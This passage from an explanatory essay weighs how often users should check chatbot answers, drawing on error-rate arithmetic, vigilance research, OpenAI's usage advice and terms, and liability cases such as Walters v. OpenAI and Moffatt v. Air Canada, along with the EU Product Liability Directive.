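As errors become rarer, people may check less and end up acting on more wrong answers. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a user checks 90% of its answers and catches 90% of the errors in those she checks. She acts on 0.95 wrong answers per hundred. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time, and she therefore checks only 10% of its answers, equally well, she acts on 1.82 wrong answers per hundred, almost twice as many.

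This effect has a limit, because she can't act on more wrong answers than the model gives. If its error rate fell below 0.95%, she would be better off than with the old model even if she never checked anything. She also saves time by checking less, which may be worth a few more small mistakes.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a drug leaflet is a different task, so the figures don't apply to it. But the experiment suggests that a check that catches 90% of errors today may catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

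Some teachers have concluded that a little unreliability keeps students alert. Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, accepts that attention drops as tools improve, and compares ChatGPT to self-driving cars that still need an attentive driver. But he asks professors who want an imperfect AI teaching assistant why they don't choose a textbook with known errors. This is a good objection, because deliberate errors would harm people who don't check, and a non-expert might never learn which statements were false.

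### What developers and researchers consider reliable enough

OpenAI does not claim that ChatGPT is reliable enough to use without checking. Its help page recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", and its *Responsible and safe use* advises keeping a human involved in important work. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, professionals who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should also always verify its information and exercise their own judgement about patients.

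Heath interviewed Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, for The Verge in August 2025 (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*). Turley expected OpenAI to keep telling users to double-check ChatGPT's answers until it was "provably more reliable than a human expert on all domains". Until then, he thought people would use it as a second opinion rather than their main source of facts. He was confident that OpenAI would eventually solve hallucinations, but not within the next quarter, and he declined to predict whether the advice to double-check would be gone in a year. It was still in place more than a year later.

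Turley's standard is too strict for small decisions. The woman can use ChatGPT to choose a film even if it knows less than a critic. Proving that ChatGPT meets the standard would also be very hard. Showing an error rate below 0.1% separately in 100 fields would take about 300,000 error-free answers, and testers would have to measure the experts' error rates too. For serious decisions, even meeting this standard may not justify skipping a check. If experts are wrong 2% of the time and ChatGPT 1%, a five-minute check is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost more than about $185.

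Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more a system does without supervision, the more reliable it needs to be. In their view, a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. A non-expert who copies an answer without checking is therefore using an assistant as if it were an autonomous system. Across the 24 months of model releases they studied, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which they measured by consistency, resistance to small changes and the quality of the models' confidence ratings. They tested only two sets of tasks, and neither measured how well a chatbot answers ordinary factual questions.

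Pan and colleagues would also count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and either abstains or refers the reasoning to a person for review. By that standard, ChatGPT could become reliable enough for some uses by leaving out advice it couldn't support, even if it gained no knowledge.

Gans argues against requiring perfection, because books, web searches and people make mistakes too. He concludes that the best hallucination rate is above zero, since a chatbot cautious enough to avoid every error would be useless. Gans co-founded a company that sells AI teaching assistants, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

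Comparing ChatGPT with other help matters most for people who have little of it. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer should compare ChatGPT with what she would otherwise rely on, such as a web search or a guess. But in the British medical trial, participants with a chatbot did no better than those who used their normal sources.

ChatGPT being more accurate than the alternative is a reason to use it but not to skip the check, because the threshold for skipping, *c*/(*dL*), does not depend on the alternative's error rate, *r*. If a friend is wrong 20% of the time and ChatGPT 5%, the tenant should prefer ChatGPT but still look up the filing deadline it gave her.

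### Who pays for a wrong answer

Under OpenAI's terms, the user bears most of the loss *L*. The *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, provide the service "as is", tell users not to rely on it as a "sole source of truth", and require them to evaluate each answer before using it. They also forbid using output about a person to make legal, medical or other important decisions about that person. Read literally, this might cover the woman's decision about her own pills, but it is probably meant for employers, lenders and others who make decisions about someone else.

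The same terms exclude indirect losses and limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover $240 at most, even if a wrong answer cost them $5,000. Most disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

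Other companies' terms are similar. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the November 2025 consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat. None gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers, and all allowed the company to change the service without notice. The researchers object that users are responsible for outputs even though they have no control over the model and get no information about how it works.

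People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more protection. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care", leaves consumers' legal rights intact and lets them sue in their local courts. The $100 limit applies only to business use. OpenAI does not exclude responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. A consumer could argue that false answers are foreseeable because the terms warn about them. OpenAI could reply that it told the consumer, in the same warning, to check the answers.

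A standing warning can protect a company in court even if it does little to make users more careful. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damages. The result might differ if a reader believed a false accusation and the person accused lost a job over it.

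A business that uses a chatbot to inform its customers is in a weaker position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues list among recent AI failures, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The customer had good reason to believe the chatbot because it was describing the airline's own prices on the airline's website.

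The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, and according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the directive applied to ChatGPT's false answers, OpenAI's terms would protect the company much less.

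Whether it does is uncertain. The preamble also states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, the EU's highest court took a similar view of printed advice under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could argue that a false answer is also information. An injured user could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas ChatGPT produced the false advice itself. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

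The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. If a court accepted that a false answer can be a defect, the woman could claim for kidney damage caused by the advice about the four-hour gap, but a litigant fined for citing an invented case could not use the directive to recover the fine.
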